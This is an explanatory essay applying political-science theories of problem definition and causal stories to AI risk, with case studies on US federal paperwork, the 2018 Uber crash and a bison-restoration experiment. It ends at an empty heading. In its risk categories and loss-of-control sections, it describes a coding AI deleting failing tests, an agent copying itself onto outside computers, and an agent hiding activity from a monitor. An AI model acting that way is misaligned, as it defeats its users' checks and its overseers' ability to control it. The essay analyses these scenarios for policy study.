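# Problem-definition theory and the AI risks that governments take up

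## What turns a harmful condition into a problem for government?

Problem-definition theory, a part of political science, studies how people come to regard a harmful condition as something government ought to change. Governments leave most harmful conditions alone, and those are not always the less serious ones. Researchers try to explain this by looking at how people describe a harm, including what they think caused it, whom they blame, and what they think anyone could do about it. They have studied subjects as different as federal forms and climate change. Legislators and officials now also hear warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), including fraud, biased software and machines that escape human direction, and they can act on only a few of them at once.

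Problem-definition theory starts by distinguishing conditions from problems. A condition is a harmful or unwelcome state of affairs that nobody yet expects government to change. The political scientist John Kingdon drew the distinction in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). His examples of conditions include bad weather, untreatable illness and poverty (reproduced in Goat Rope's *Problems and conditions*, 2009). Kingdon wrote that conditions become problems when "we come to believe that we should do something about them" (quoted in Knaggård's *Framing the Problem*, 2013).

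That belief combines two judgments, that the condition could be changed and that government in particular should bring about the change. On the first, Imperial writes in *Problem Definition*, a set of university lecture notes, that something is not a problem if you can't do anything about it. Deaths from an illness with no treatment, for example, are a misfortune, but once a drug exists, the same deaths raise the question of who pays for it.

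Even a recognised problem has to compete for officials' time. In this literature, the agenda is the short list of subjects to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. It is short because officials who concentrate on one issue have to ignore perhaps 99 others (Cairney, 2011, *Punctuated Equilibrium*). There are almost infinitely many possible issues, so people argue about how much each one matters.

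### What a problem definition contains

Janet Weiss, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, explained what people agree on when they agree that something is a problem. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) describes a problem definition as a package of ideas that includes an account, sometimes only implied, of the causes and consequences of some undesirable circumstances, and a theory of how to improve them.

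The parts constrain one another, so accepting an account of the cause limits the remedies to a short list. In Imperial's example, American policymakers treated dirty city air as an environmental problem, and the Clean Air Act imposed technical controls on cars and emissions. If they had treated it as an energy or transport problem, they might have turned to transport planning, the siting of industry and incentives for energy efficiency.

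Textbooks put problem definition at the start of the policy process, and Weiss agreed. The opening definition affects which evidence people consider relevant, who takes part, and how they later judge success. But she gave definition two further roles. It is a weapon in the struggle over policy, because legislators can pass a bill without agreeing on its purpose, and advocates keep pressing their own definitions through debate and implementation. It is also a result of policymaking. When one definition wins, officials change the words they use, different people have to justify themselves, and groups that had stayed out begin to take part. Weiss thought these changes might matter as much as the legal changes that come with them.

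### Federal paperwork, 1942 to 1980

Weiss developed these claims by studying the forms that the US federal government makes people fill in. Agencies need information to run programmes for a large population, but people dislike supplying it. The government collected little information before the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's economic legislation of the 1930s. The New Deal brought a wave of forms and surveys, and the Second World War brought another, because conscription, price controls and the allocation of materials all required data.

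Congress responded with the Federal Reports Act of 1942. The Act let agencies collect whatever data their officials judged necessary for their work. The Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, checked most requests, but was to refuse one only if another agency already collected the same data or if the request was clearly improper.

Weiss calls the thinking behind the Act the Government Intelligence definition, using "intelligence" to mean information. On this view, officials knew what information they needed, and people who complained didn't understand why. The only real fault was duplication, when two agencies asked the same firm for the same thing. Poor coordination caused it, so the remedy was a central office to coordinate requests. This definition held for about thirty years. The Bureau approved nearly every request. Congressional committees occasionally denounced the mass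 of forms, but nobody seriously proposed changing the procedure.

Gerald Ford, who became president in August 1974, took up regulatory reform. Congress and the independent agencies blocked many of his initiatives, but the White House could largely control the part that dealt with paperwork. That December, Congress created a Commission on Federal Paperwork. Ford told small business owners that the federal government had 5,146 different forms, and in March 1976 he ordered the executive agencies to cut the number by a tenth before the end of June. The agencies met the target, often by stapling several short forms into one. Ford then asked them to cut the hours spent filling in forms instead.

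People who held the new definition, which Weiss calls Paperwork Reduction, blamed the bureaucrats. They reasoned that an agency would always ask for too much information because it enjoyed the benefit while somebody else did the work of supplying it. They therefore wanted to make it harder for agencies to ask. An executive order that President Jimmy Carter signed in November 1979 gave each agency a yearly budget of burden-hours, the time people spend answering its questions. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Carter signed in December 1980 although five cabinet secretaries had pleaded with him not to, put much of the scheme into law and instructed the budget office to cut the hours by 25 percent.

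| | Government Intelligence (in law from 1942) | Paperwork Reduction (after 1974) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should decide what government needs to know | Agency officials | Congress |
| What a complaint shows | A citizen who does not appreciate a legitimate need | A citizen with a legitimate grievance |
| Cause of unreasonable burden | Agencies that fail to coordinate | Bureaucrats who gain from information and shift its cost to others |
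| Evidence that counts | Duplicate requests and the number of reports | The hours and dollars that respondents spend |
| Remedy | Central checks for duplication | Strict tests of usefulness and a cap on each agency's hours |

The burden had barely changed, as far as anyone measured it. The budget office approved about 5,000 reports a year for 35 years, and this was the only figure it recorded throughout. The number rose when the government imposed economic controls and fell when the controls ended, most recently from 5,700 to 5,000 between 1973 and 1974. Hours are a better measure, but the office counted them only from 1968. They rose from 110 million that year to 168 million in 1973, then fell to 122 million in 1974. So the burden was already falling when Ford and Congress took up the issue, and they were not responding to a crisis. Weiss concedes that the tax authority and the bank regulators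 were exempt from the 1942 Act, so their demands may have grown without being counted, though nobody brought Congress systematic evidence that they had.

The evidence people put forward did change. The Commission's staff found the count of reports too dull. They tried the number of sheets of paper and the height of a stack of forms, then settled on a cost of more than $100 billion a year, or about $500 for each person in the country. The Commission called a substantial portion of this unnecessary. Weiss comments that even if no one knew which portion, $100 billion was self-evidently too much, and politicians kept repeating the figure. Kingdon had noticed the same habit among advocates in general. *How to set the agenda for hepatitis C* quotes his observation that "constructing an indicator and getting others to agree to its worth" becomes one of their main preoccupations.

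The agencies defended themselves poorly because they had accepted their opponents' terms. The head of the Energy Research and Development Administration called one bill's goal laudable, then warned that its procedures would hinder his agency's work. The Central Intelligence Agency made the same kind of argument in 1979. An agency that pleads for special treatment concedes that asking questions is an imposition. After the new definition was accepted, officials called every standardised question "paperwork", including those on census and tax forms, and said that a family applying for a benefit it wanted was incurring a "burden".

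Critics had attacked federal forms for years without effect before the government took up the problem in the mid-1970s. Weiss explains the timing by the political climate after Vietnam and Watergate, when politicians of both parties believed that voters had lost faith in federal officials. Republicans could use the paperwork issue to restrain the agencies, and Democrats could use it to oppose big government without opposing any domestic programme. Cairney's account of stable policy also fits the earlier period. In that account, small circles of officials and interest groups keep a subject to themselves by presenting it as technical or dull, and they lose control of it when someone redefines it in terms that attract a wider audience.

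The case cannot show how much the new definition mattered on its own, because the definition, a president's personal backing and a shift in public mood all arrived within about two years. Weiss herself calls advocacy necessary but not sufficient, and says that nothing made the outcome inevitable. The case is much better evidence that a problem can rise to the top of government without any measured increase in the harm.

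### Streams, windows and the features advocates dispute

As Weiss cautioned, a new definition may or may not help a problem on to the agenda. Kingdon explains what else has to happen by dividing policymaking into three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people press for attention to a condition. They draw on indicators (routine statistics), feedback from existing programmes, and focusing events (sudden harmful events that officials and the public notice at the same time). In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, whether or not anyone has asked for them. In the politics stream, elections and the public mood give officeholders a motive to act or to leave things alone.

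A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for advocates who try to bring the three together. If they miss the window, they "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", according to a passage quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. The paperwork advocates used their window, when they had a striking number, a sympathetic president and 770 detailed recommendations from the Commission.

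Proposals often have to exist before officials notice the problem, because attention tends to shift to something else before anyone can design a remedy from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). When a window opens, officials may still choose a poor remedy. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* describes two consecutive occasions on which policymakers reacted quickly to events outside their control and chose solutions that did not resolve the problem. An adopted policy can also fail in execution, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats as a separate subject.

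Knaggård objects that in Kingdon's scheme, problems seem to arise directly from statistics and disasters. She argues that someone has to interpret a temperature record or a flood before it means anything politically. She calls the people who do this knowledge brokers. They present a condition as something government should deal with, without recommending a particular policy.

In Knaggård's study of Swedish and international climate policy between 1975 and 2007, scientists were important problem brokers. One was the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had strong connections to Sweden's Social Democratic government. The scientists promoted the definition that human emissions cause climate change and should fall, without specifying how to reduce them. Knaggård found that persistence and access to policymakers were crucial to its acceptance, and she adds the broker's credibility as another factor.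 She does not treat the quality of the underlying knowledge as the deciding factor.

Two other political scientists, David Rochefort and Roger Cobb, broke problem definitions down into the features that advocates contest. The list below largely follows Imperial's summary.

- **Causality:** whether someone intended the harm or it came about by accident, whether the cause is simple or complex, and whether there is anyone to blame.
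- **Severity:** how bad the harm is.
- **Incidence:** whether it is growing, stable or declining, and which classes or age groups it falls on.
- **Novelty:** whether it is unprecedented or familiar.
- **Proximity:** whether it touches the listener personally or only concerns society in general.
- **Crisis:** whether it amounts to an emergency.
- **Affected population:** what sort of people the problem involves.
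- **Solution:** whether a remedy exists, whether people find it acceptable, and whether they can afford it.

Ford's phrase about the "growing suffocation" of paperwork was a claim about incidence that the available figures did not support. Expressing a severe national total as $500 per person made it proximate. A harm's novelty may attract notice, but it also makes officials less likely to have a remedy ready.

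Weiss, Kingdon, and Rochefort and Cobb explain why officials attend to some harms and pass over others, and the reasons can be independent of how large the harms are. The paperwork count, for example, was about the same in the decades when elected officials mostly ignored it as in the year they took it up. A definition's political success or failure also doesn't show whether it is sound. Weiss thought Paperwork Reduction was the better analysis, but she still regretted that its success damaged respect for expertise and trust in government. Likewise, official neglect of an AI risk is not evidence that the risk is small or that the neglect is scandalous, and judging how dangerous an AI system is requires studying AI systems.

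### The categories of AI risk

The harms that people attribute to AI fall into five rough categories.

- **Misuse** is harm that people cause by using AI deliberately for a harmful end. A fraudster clones a young woman's voice and telephones her parents to ask for money.
- **Accident and misalignment** cover harm that nobody intended. The system may simply fail, or it may pursue something other than what its makers wanted, which is what researchers mean by misalignment. A programmer tells a coding system to make some software pass its tests, and the system deletes the tests.
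- **Loss of control** is the risk that AI systems act outside human direction and that people cannot regain control, or can do so only at great cost. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, copies itself on to outside computers, and its operators cannot find all the copies.
- **Structural risk** is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or faulty system. Several rival companies each shorten their safety testing because they expect the others to release first.
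- **Present harms** already fall on identifiable people, and discrimination is the usual example. Hiring software trained on a firm's past decisions ranks women's applications below men's.

The boundaries between these risks are loose. Loss of control may well begin as misalignment, but it differs in that people cannot readily correct it afterwards. The labels are also partly problem definitions, since most of them imply a cause.

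If a chatbot helps a teenager break into a hospital's records, a prosecutor is likely to see misuse. An engineer may see failed safeguards, and an economist may see a company that released its product too early because a competitor was about to. Each is telling what the political scientist Deborah Stone calls a causal story, an account that attributes a harm to a cause and so implies that someone, or no one, is responsible. Each account also makes the matter the business of a different part of government, which may or may not have the legal mandate to deal with it. Imperial cites a warning by Bardwell, a writer on environmental disputes, that people tend to define new problems like old ones and so overlook more effective remedies. In the hospital case the old problem is computer crime, and a government that already has laws and police units for it will find the prosecutor's account the easiest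 to accept.

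## What causal stories are told about AI harm, and whom do they blame?

The prosecutor, the engineer and the economist in the hospital case could agree on every fact and still disagree about whose behaviour has to change. Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022) that people fight over problem definitions largely by fighting over causes. She also explained why accusers and the accused tend to prefer different kinds of cause.

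### Stone's four kinds of cause

Stone began with two ways people make sense of events. They may see an event as natural, meaning undirected and purely physical, so that people can at best soften its effects. Or they may see it as social, meaning that somebody's will caused it, so that somebody could have acted differently. A failed harvest looks natural until a farmer shows that a company upstream drained the river. His claim is partly factual, since anyone can measure the river, and partly moral, since it holds the company responsible for the lost crop. *Individual Interpretation Matters* (Adams, 2012) quotes Stone's remark that causal arguments move "situations intellectually from the realm of fate to the realm of human agency".

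Stone then sorted causes by whether the action behind a harm was purposeful or unguided, and whether anyone intended the consequences. The examples below come from Adams's version of the table, which draws on Stone's article and her later book *Policy Paradox*.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: machines that perform as designed but cause harm; brainwashed people | Accidental cause: nature; weather |
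| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: oppression; conspiracies that work | Inadvertent cause: carelessness; unforeseen side effects |

Intentional cause includes any action taken with full knowledge of its consequences, even if nobody wanted the harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling their pollution.

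With an inadvertent cause, people act on purpose but cause harm they did not intend. Adams mentions a welfare programme that leaves its recipients dependent on the government, which is how opponents of such programmes tend to describe them. Carelessness and ignorance also count as inadvertent causes.

Mechanical cause, the least intuitive of the four, is when somebody wants a result but leaves the work to people, machines or routines that carry it out without guidance. Adams's example is an official who mishandles a tax return by processing it absent-mindedly. *Developing Causal Stories* quotes Stone's description of the machines and other intermediaries as "designed, programmed, or trained by humans".

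Adams lists only nature and weather in the accidental cell, but Stone's own cell is usually quoted with a further example, "machines that run amok". A harmful machine can therefore fall on either side of the top row. If it performed as designed, people can ask who designed it and for what purpose. If it ran amok, they treat it much as they would a storm. Much of the argument about AI concerns which description fits.

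### Why accusers argue for intent and the accused for accident

Stone thought that accident and intent were the strongest positions in a political dispute, because nobody is responsible for an accident and anyone who knowingly causes harm is fully responsible for it. Mechanical and inadvertent causes are weaker positions for both sides, because they leave the accused with some responsibility and plenty of excuses. So people who want government to act try to show that a harm was as close to intentional as the evidence allows, while the people they accuse try to show that it was closer to an accident. According to Stone, "the weakest defense is to show inadvertence", especially when the accused claim that nobody foresaw the consequences.

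Her examples include some well-known campaigning books. Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) attacked the belief that careless workers caused their own injuries, and blamed employers who would not pay for safe machinery. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that car makers had knowingly skimped on safety, at a time when most discussion of road deaths was about bad driving.

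Stone thought a causal story could do more than challenge or defend the existing order, and Nader's case shows how. It can assign responsibility, here to the manufacturers, who might then have to change their cars or pay compensation. It can also give authority to whoever claims to be able to fix the problem. If crashes are blamed on badly designed steering columns instead of reckless drivers, they become a matter for safety engineers and the officials who employ them, rather than the traffic police. Finally, it can create alliances among victims, because people hurt in separate crashes could all blame the same manufacturer instead of each blaming a different driver.

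Some harms have no such manufacturer because they come out of systems with too many interacting parts for anyone to oversee, or out of habits built into institutions over decades. Stone called these complex causes and thought them of little use in politics, even when accurate. They offer no single point of control and nobody who could plausibly take responsibility, so a legislator who accepts the explanation still doesn't know what to do. In practice a complex cause works much like an accident, because everyone involved can claim to be innocent. Stone also thought a causal story did better if acting on it would not require a radical redistribution of wealth or power, and acting on complex explanations often would.

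### Responsibility for the cause and responsibility for the remedy

Stone's table sorts claims about who caused a harm, which does not settle who has to deal with it. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield had already distinguished causal responsibility, a belief about what produces a harm, from political responsibility, the duty to do something about it. A government that did nothing to cause an epidemic may still have political responsibility for ending it.

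Gusfield's case was drink-driving in the United States. When a drunk man drives home from a bar and kills someone, his drinking is one cause of the death. Others are the design of the car, the state of the road, the decision to allow a bar that customers can reach only by car, and the lack of a late bus. Americans settled on the drinking driver as the cause and treated him as a moral failure. That put the police and the courts in charge of the remedy, and car makers, planners and alcohol sellers were held far less responsible.

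Gusfield explained the outcome partly by what he called ownership of a public problem, the ability to create and later influence its public definition. Owners are the people reporters call and committees invite. Other groups try to avoid any connection with a problem because it could harm them, and the alcohol industry had good reason to prefer that people talk about irresponsible drivers.

AI risks also have would-be owners. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that people worried about misuse looked for lessons to biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can be used for good or harm, while people worried about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Each group of experts brings remedies it already knows. The first has experience reviewing dangerous research before publication, for instance, and the second knows how to make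 software less prone to fail. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, who study how bad outcomes that nobody wanted come about. Both were political scientists, so they were also claiming part-ownership for their own discipline.

Unlike the brewers, AI developers both build the systems that might get out of control and employ many of the people who know most about how that could happen. A committee that wants to understand the risk will probably have to ask the companies it may later want to regulate.

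### Where the AI risks fall in the table

Misuse belongs under intentional cause. The fraudster who clones a young woman's voice wants her parents' money and knows what he is doing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the clearest cases of misuse involve malicious motives, and that people who see a harm as misuse look for ways to change the culprit's incentives or keep the technology away from him. The company that sold the voice-cloning software did not intend any fraud, so its part in the harm was inadvertent and less blameworthy. As long as there is a fraudster to arrest, most people will blame him first, which also suits the company.

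Accidents and misalignment do not fit in a single causal category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. The crash counts as accidental if no reasonable engineer could have foreseen the failure, and inadvertent if somebody was careless. The coding system that deletes all the tests it fails is closer to mechanical cause, because deleting them is one way to meet the target its user set.

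Discrimination by hiring software fits best under inadvertent cause. The firm bought the software on purpose to find good recruits, and it ranked women lower as a side effect of being trained on old decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise speak of "accidental algorithmic bias", and think a single company or country can deal with it. Critics may reply that the old decisions are the real problem. On their account, the software has copied a pattern that managers created over many years, so a firm that corrects the software but keeps the managers has fixed very little. This is an institutional explanation, one of Stone's complex causes. Other critics see the harm as closer to intentional, because a vendor who has seen the evidence of bias and keeps selling the product is acting knowingly.

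The inadvertent reading has the advantage that no one has to prove what the firm was thinking. American employment law has long allowed workers to challenge a hiring test for its effects without showing that the employer meant to discriminate. Stone considers inadvertence weak ground in political argument, but a legal rule like this can make up for some of the weakness.

Structural risk is complex cause almost by definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced their structural perspective because they thought the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents drew attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. The causes often go back much further. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and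 some historians think this helped to bring on the war, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended. (Other historians disagree, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

They tell the perspectives apart by asking how much the risk would have dropped if one person had behaved differently, for instance if a criminal had been less malicious or an engineer more patient. If it would have dropped a lot, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. If it would have stayed about the same, the trouble lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. For example, AI might make it easier to track another country's missile submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate could then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve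 any AI.

Politically, this has the defects Stone described. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose that everyone change course together, which requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on limits, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. They acknowledge that even then success isn't guaranteed. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as an encouraging example. However, the ozone problem came from a small family of chemicals that relatively few companies made, so governments had an obvious point of control. It is less clear what governments could control in a race between AI developers.

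### One fatal crash

The same authors describe several competing causal stories about one death. In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which made the crash look like a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

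The engineers disabled the brake deliberately but did not want anyone to die, so the harm is better classed as something between inadvertence and intent than as an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace it further back, to the career and market pressures that made the choice attractive. They think more or better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also required changing those pressures, which countries usually do through regulation and legal liability.

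Prosecutors took a narrower view. They decided they had no basis for charging the company and instead charged the safety driver, who was behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A criminal case needs a defendant, and she was the person nearest to the harm. Her prosecution is compatible with everything Zwetsloot and Dafoe say about the causes, but it illustrates well their complaint that people focus on the last step.

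### Four accounts of a loss of control

Loss of control is harder to assign to one kind of cause than any of the other risks, because people can describe the same event under several kinds without getting a fact wrong. For example, the agent that copies itself on to outside computers might escape during a company's test, and some of the copies might interfere with a payment system.

| Account | Kind of cause | Culprit | Remedy it implies |
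|---|---|---|---|
| The agent behaved in a way that nobody could have predicted | Accidental | Nobody | Emergency plans, backup systems, more research |
| The company ran the test without adequate isolation or monitoring | Inadvertent, or intentional if the company knew the danger | The developer and its managers | Legal liability, compulsory testing, inspections, licences |
| The agent did what its training had rewarded | Mechanical | Whoever chose the training method and the goals | Different training methods, outside review of training, limits on what developers may build |
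| The company cut its testing short because its rivals were about to release | Complex | No single firm; the competition between firms or countries | Rules that bind all competitors, international agreements |

A company in this position has good reason to prefer the accidental account. But several AI developers have warned publicly for years that their systems might escape control, so they can't easily say that the danger was unforeseeable. Their critics can use the same warnings to move the negligence account closer to intent, arguing that a firm that knew the danger and went ahead took a calculated risk with other people's property. A developer that had never mentioned the danger would be easier to defend in this one respect, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to keep quiet.

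The account based on training fits its cell less neatly than the table suggests. A mechanical cause is supposed to have intended consequences, but nobody at the company intended the copying. They perhaps intended the agent to finish long tasks without giving up. The training rewarded finishing, and the agent found that extra computers helped. Whether the consequence was "intended" then depends on whether one looks at what the developers wanted, what they rewarded, or what the agent was trying to bring about. These three seldom differed so much in older machines. Someone who stresses the developers' wishes will call the harm inadvertent, and someone who stresses the reward will call it mechanical.

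The competitive account appeals to more people than one would expect from Stone's theory. Campaigners can use it to argue for common rules, and companies can use it to present a decision to cut corners as something the market forced on them. Governments do much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that his country would take the path to autonomous weapons only "if it turns out our adversaries do". An adversary could say the same about the United States, and both would be sincere.

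Evidence can favour one account over another, but it will rarely rule out the rest. Internal emails might show whether engineers had warned the managers. If other agents trained in the same way also copy themselves, the training looks more important and bad luck less so. If rival companies shortened their tests in the same month, the account that blames competition gains some support. But several accounts could be true at once. A firm may have been careless because its rivals made it hurry, and its training method may have made carelessness especially dangerous. Officials would still have to decide which cause to act on. They faced this choice in 2026, when AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

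### Can people blame the AI system itself?

Stone assumed that only people act with purpose. Her table puts machines in the top row, for unguided actions, where they either carry out somebody's design or run amok. But an AI agent that makes a plan, hides its activity from a monitor and tries another route when the first one fails appears to act with purpose. It may not have intentions in the sense that a person does, and philosophers disagree about that, but a causal story only requires an audience that finds the description natural. When people read that an agent "lied" or "schemed", the agent becomes the villain, and the harm moves to the table's intentional cell without any human being there to blame.

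This is a gap in the scheme, and it has awkward political consequences. Intent is supposed to be the accuser's strongest charge because it identifies someone who can stop, pay or go to prison. An AI system can be switched off, if its operators can find it, but it has no money or reputation to lose, and nobody knows whether punishment would mean anything to it. A developer could therefore welcome the story of a scheming machine, because it makes the company look like another victim. Advocates of stricter control might tell the same story to show that such systems are too dangerous to build.

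Gusfield distinguishes causal from political responsibility, so one can say that an AI system caused a harm and still hold people politically responsible, since only people can carry that responsibility. For example, English coroners' juries could for centuries declare an object forfeit if it had killed someone, and in the 1840s they applied the rule to railway locomotives. Although the juries held the engine accountable, in practice the railway company paid. Parliament abolished the procedure in 1846. The most useful thing to check about any story that blames an AI may be whether its owner still pays.

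Adding a fifth cell to the table for artificial culprits would therefore be a mistake. The existing cells can accommodate the question that matters for policy, which is who trained, deployed or failed to restrain the system, and what they knew. But the table cannot predict whether the public will ask that question once people can direct their anger at a machine.

### An experiment on blame

Stone based her claim that intent is the most persuasive charge on her reading of political disputes. In 2012, Adams tested part of it on undergraduates at a large public university, using a local controversy over whether to restore wild bison to public grassland in eastern Montana. Ranchers graze cattle on much of that land, and many opposed the idea.

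She and her colleagues wrote four short texts. Two argued for restoring the bison and two against, and in each pair one text described an inadvertent cause and the other an intentional one. In the pro-restoration text with an inadvertent cause, Montanans had become used to thinking of bison as livestock and had limited the animals' prospects without meaning to. In the one with an intentional cause, self-interested ranchers were using misinformation and fear to keep bison off public land. A fifth text, the control, gave neutral facts about bison. Each student read one text, assigned at random, and answered six opinion questions before and after, each on a seven-point scale. Of the 880 people who started the survey, 757 finished it.

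Adams grouped the readers of each text by whether they had supported restoration beforehand, opposed it or been in the middle, and checked whether each group's opinions had moved. She also compared each text with the control, adjusting for the students' knowledge of the subject, political ideology and earlier preference. The last column below gives the t-statistic from this second analysis, which measures an effect against the random variation in the data. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance, and negative values mean movement against restoration.

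| Text | Groups whose opinion moved significantly, out of three | t-statistic against the control |
|---|---|---|
| For restoration, inadvertent cause | 1 | 1.54 |
| For restoration, intentional cause | 3 | 3.00 |
| Against restoration, inadvertent cause | 1 | 0.05 |
| Against restoration, intentional cause | 2 | −1.99 |

All the significant shifts went in the direction the text argued for, and readers of the control did not change their minds. The texts that alleged intent even moved people who had started on the other side. These results support Stone, but Adams used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. The overall pattern holds under the more usual two-sided test, but only three of the five significant results for intentional cause would remain significant, and neither of the two for inadvertent cause.

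In one of those two weaker results, supporters of restoration became less keen after reading the inadvertent-cause text against it, which treats the near-extinction of the bison as a tragic mistake and the advocates of restoration as well-meaning. Adams suggests that if nobody was to blame for the loss, readers may have felt that nobody today had to put it right. That would make inadvertence a better defence than Stone supposed. An AI company might try a similar defence by calling an escape an honest mistake in a difficult new field.

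The bigger problem is that the texts differed in much more than the kind of cause. The intentional text against restoration included warnings that bison would knock down fences and might spread terrible diseases to cattle, and a suggestion that advocates might really want to drive ranchers off their land. The inadvertent version contained none of this. Students may have responded to the diseases, or to the general tone of alarm. The intentional texts also accused the other side in the present dispute of bad behaviour, but they did not really change the cause of the original harm, since all four texts called the near-extinction of the bison a tragic mistake. Adams therefore showed that an attack on an opponent's motives, together with some frightening details, moved opinion more than a gentler text did.

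She also didn't test the intentional and inadvertent texts directly against each other, which is the comparison needed to test the theory. The effects were small. Together with knowledge, ideology and earlier preference, the texts explained about 6 to 12 percent of the variation in how much opinions changed. The students answered the second set of questions shortly after reading, so the experiment didn't measure whether the effect lasted. Adams and three colleagues later published a chapter on the persuasiveness of intentional causes, *The Blame Game* (Shanahan, Adams and colleagues, 2014).

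A better test for AI would change only the explanation and keep the event, the damage and the tone the same. Readers could learn that an agent had escaped from a company's computers, and then that the cause was an unforeseeable fault, a manager's decision to skip a test, the way the agent was trained, or pressure from a rival. The researchers could ask readers separately whom they blamed and who should act, since Gusfield gives good reason to expect the two answers to differ. They would also need to ask officials, who may be less swayed than students by a story with a clear villain and more worried about whether they have the power to act.

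## Which AI risks fit an existing agency's mandate and tools?

Officials who accept a causal story still need the legal power to act on it. An agency's mandate, meaning the subjects and powers that law assigns to it, largely determines what its staff can do. If a new harm falls within the mandate, they already have a budget, inspectors, a way to receive complaints, and a legislative committee that will question them if they do nothing. If it falls outside every mandate, somebody first has to write a law and decide who will be in charge, and the policy window may close before they finish. In the hospital case, the police could investigate the teenager on the day of the break-in, but in most countries no official could fine the developer merely for releasing its product too early.

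In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) conclude that the definition of an AI system in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, mainly establishes jurisdiction. Regulators can use it to claim authority over AI, but it gives them little idea of what to look for. Tomić and Štimac would prefer to divide an AI product into its decision model, data and interface, and list the problems that can arise in each, so that regulators could divide the work among themselves.

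### How institutions divide up a problem

*Political Limits to the Processing of Policy Problems* (May, Jochim and Pump, 2013) examines why American policymakers so often deal with one part of a complicated problem and neglect the rest. One of its examples is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which harmed the ocean and the fishing towns of the Gulf of Mexico. Policymakers concentrated on what the oil company BP should pay to local economies.

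They put forward propositions about three forces, one of which is interest engagement. Policymakers' attention fragments when rival coalitions press different versions of a problem, or when too few organised groups care about it. A disaster doesn't make up for the lack of such groups, because somebody has to keep using it as an argument after the news coverage ends.

How governments handle a problem also depends on how closely the relevant committees and agencies work together. Closely linked institutions pass a problem along familiar channels and know that they will share the credit or the blame. But the usual people are involved, and they tend to treat a new problem like an old one. In the 2008 financial crisis, the close-knit congressional banking committees could not deal with everything that was going wrong in time, so power gathered around the Treasury secretary and the chairman of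 the Federal Reserve. When the links are loose, each institution defines the problem to suit its own powers, and they pull policy in different directions.

Partisan conflict makes veto points, the steps in a procedure where someone can block a decision, more valuable to the opposing party. A single veto does the most damage when institutions handle a problem one after another, since supporters of a proposal can sometimes get around a veto when institutions work in parallel.

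May and colleagues then read existing accounts of ten American problems and sorted the problems by how engaged interest groups and the public were and by how closely the institutions were linked.

| Pattern | Engagement of interests | Links between institutions | Problems | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractured | Strong | Weak | Climate change; terrorism and extreme events | Partial solutions |
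| Allied | Strong | Strong | Financial crisis; health care; school education | Reforms that remain unstable |
| Bureaucratic | Weak | Strong | Drug abuse; food safety; obesity | Decisions left to the agencies |
| Anemic | Weak | Weak | Ocean health; security of critical infrastructure | Little or nothing |

Climate change is an example of the fractured pattern. Congressional committees on agriculture, energy, natural resources, small business and tax each worked on their own part of the problem, on their own timetables. Meanwhile, rival coalitions fought over the Kyoto Protocol and the two parties moved further apart.

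The 2010 overhaul of financial regulation was allied policymaking. Few newcomers joined the discussion, and everyone involved knew they would share the consequences of failure. They passed a reform but narrowed it to the stability of the financial system and weakened it further to win over a small group of moderate Republicans.

Food safety was usually a bureaucratic issue, handled by experts and officials. American food law had developed piecemeal since 1906, in response to individual contaminated products. Senators held up a reform for over a year, then passed it 73 to 25 after producers had to recall more than half a billion eggs. The reform gave wider powers to the Food and Drug Administration, which already inspected food.

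Ocean health is the anemic case. Two national commissions had called its decline serious, and almost nobody in Congress opposed reform, but hardly anyone championed it. More than 140 laws covered the oceans, and at least six cabinet departments and dozens of agencies shared responsibility for them. So a mandate alone is not enough, and it probably helps most when one agency clearly has the job and the others know it.

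The study supports the argument about mandates only loosely. May and colleagues call their own assessments impressionistic, and they judged both the politics and the results from the same accounts, so the cases may fit the patterns less neatly than the study suggests. They did not measure how fast officials responded. They also say they haven't explained how the patterns come about, and suspect that some interests benefit when a problem stays neglected.

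### The tools governments already have

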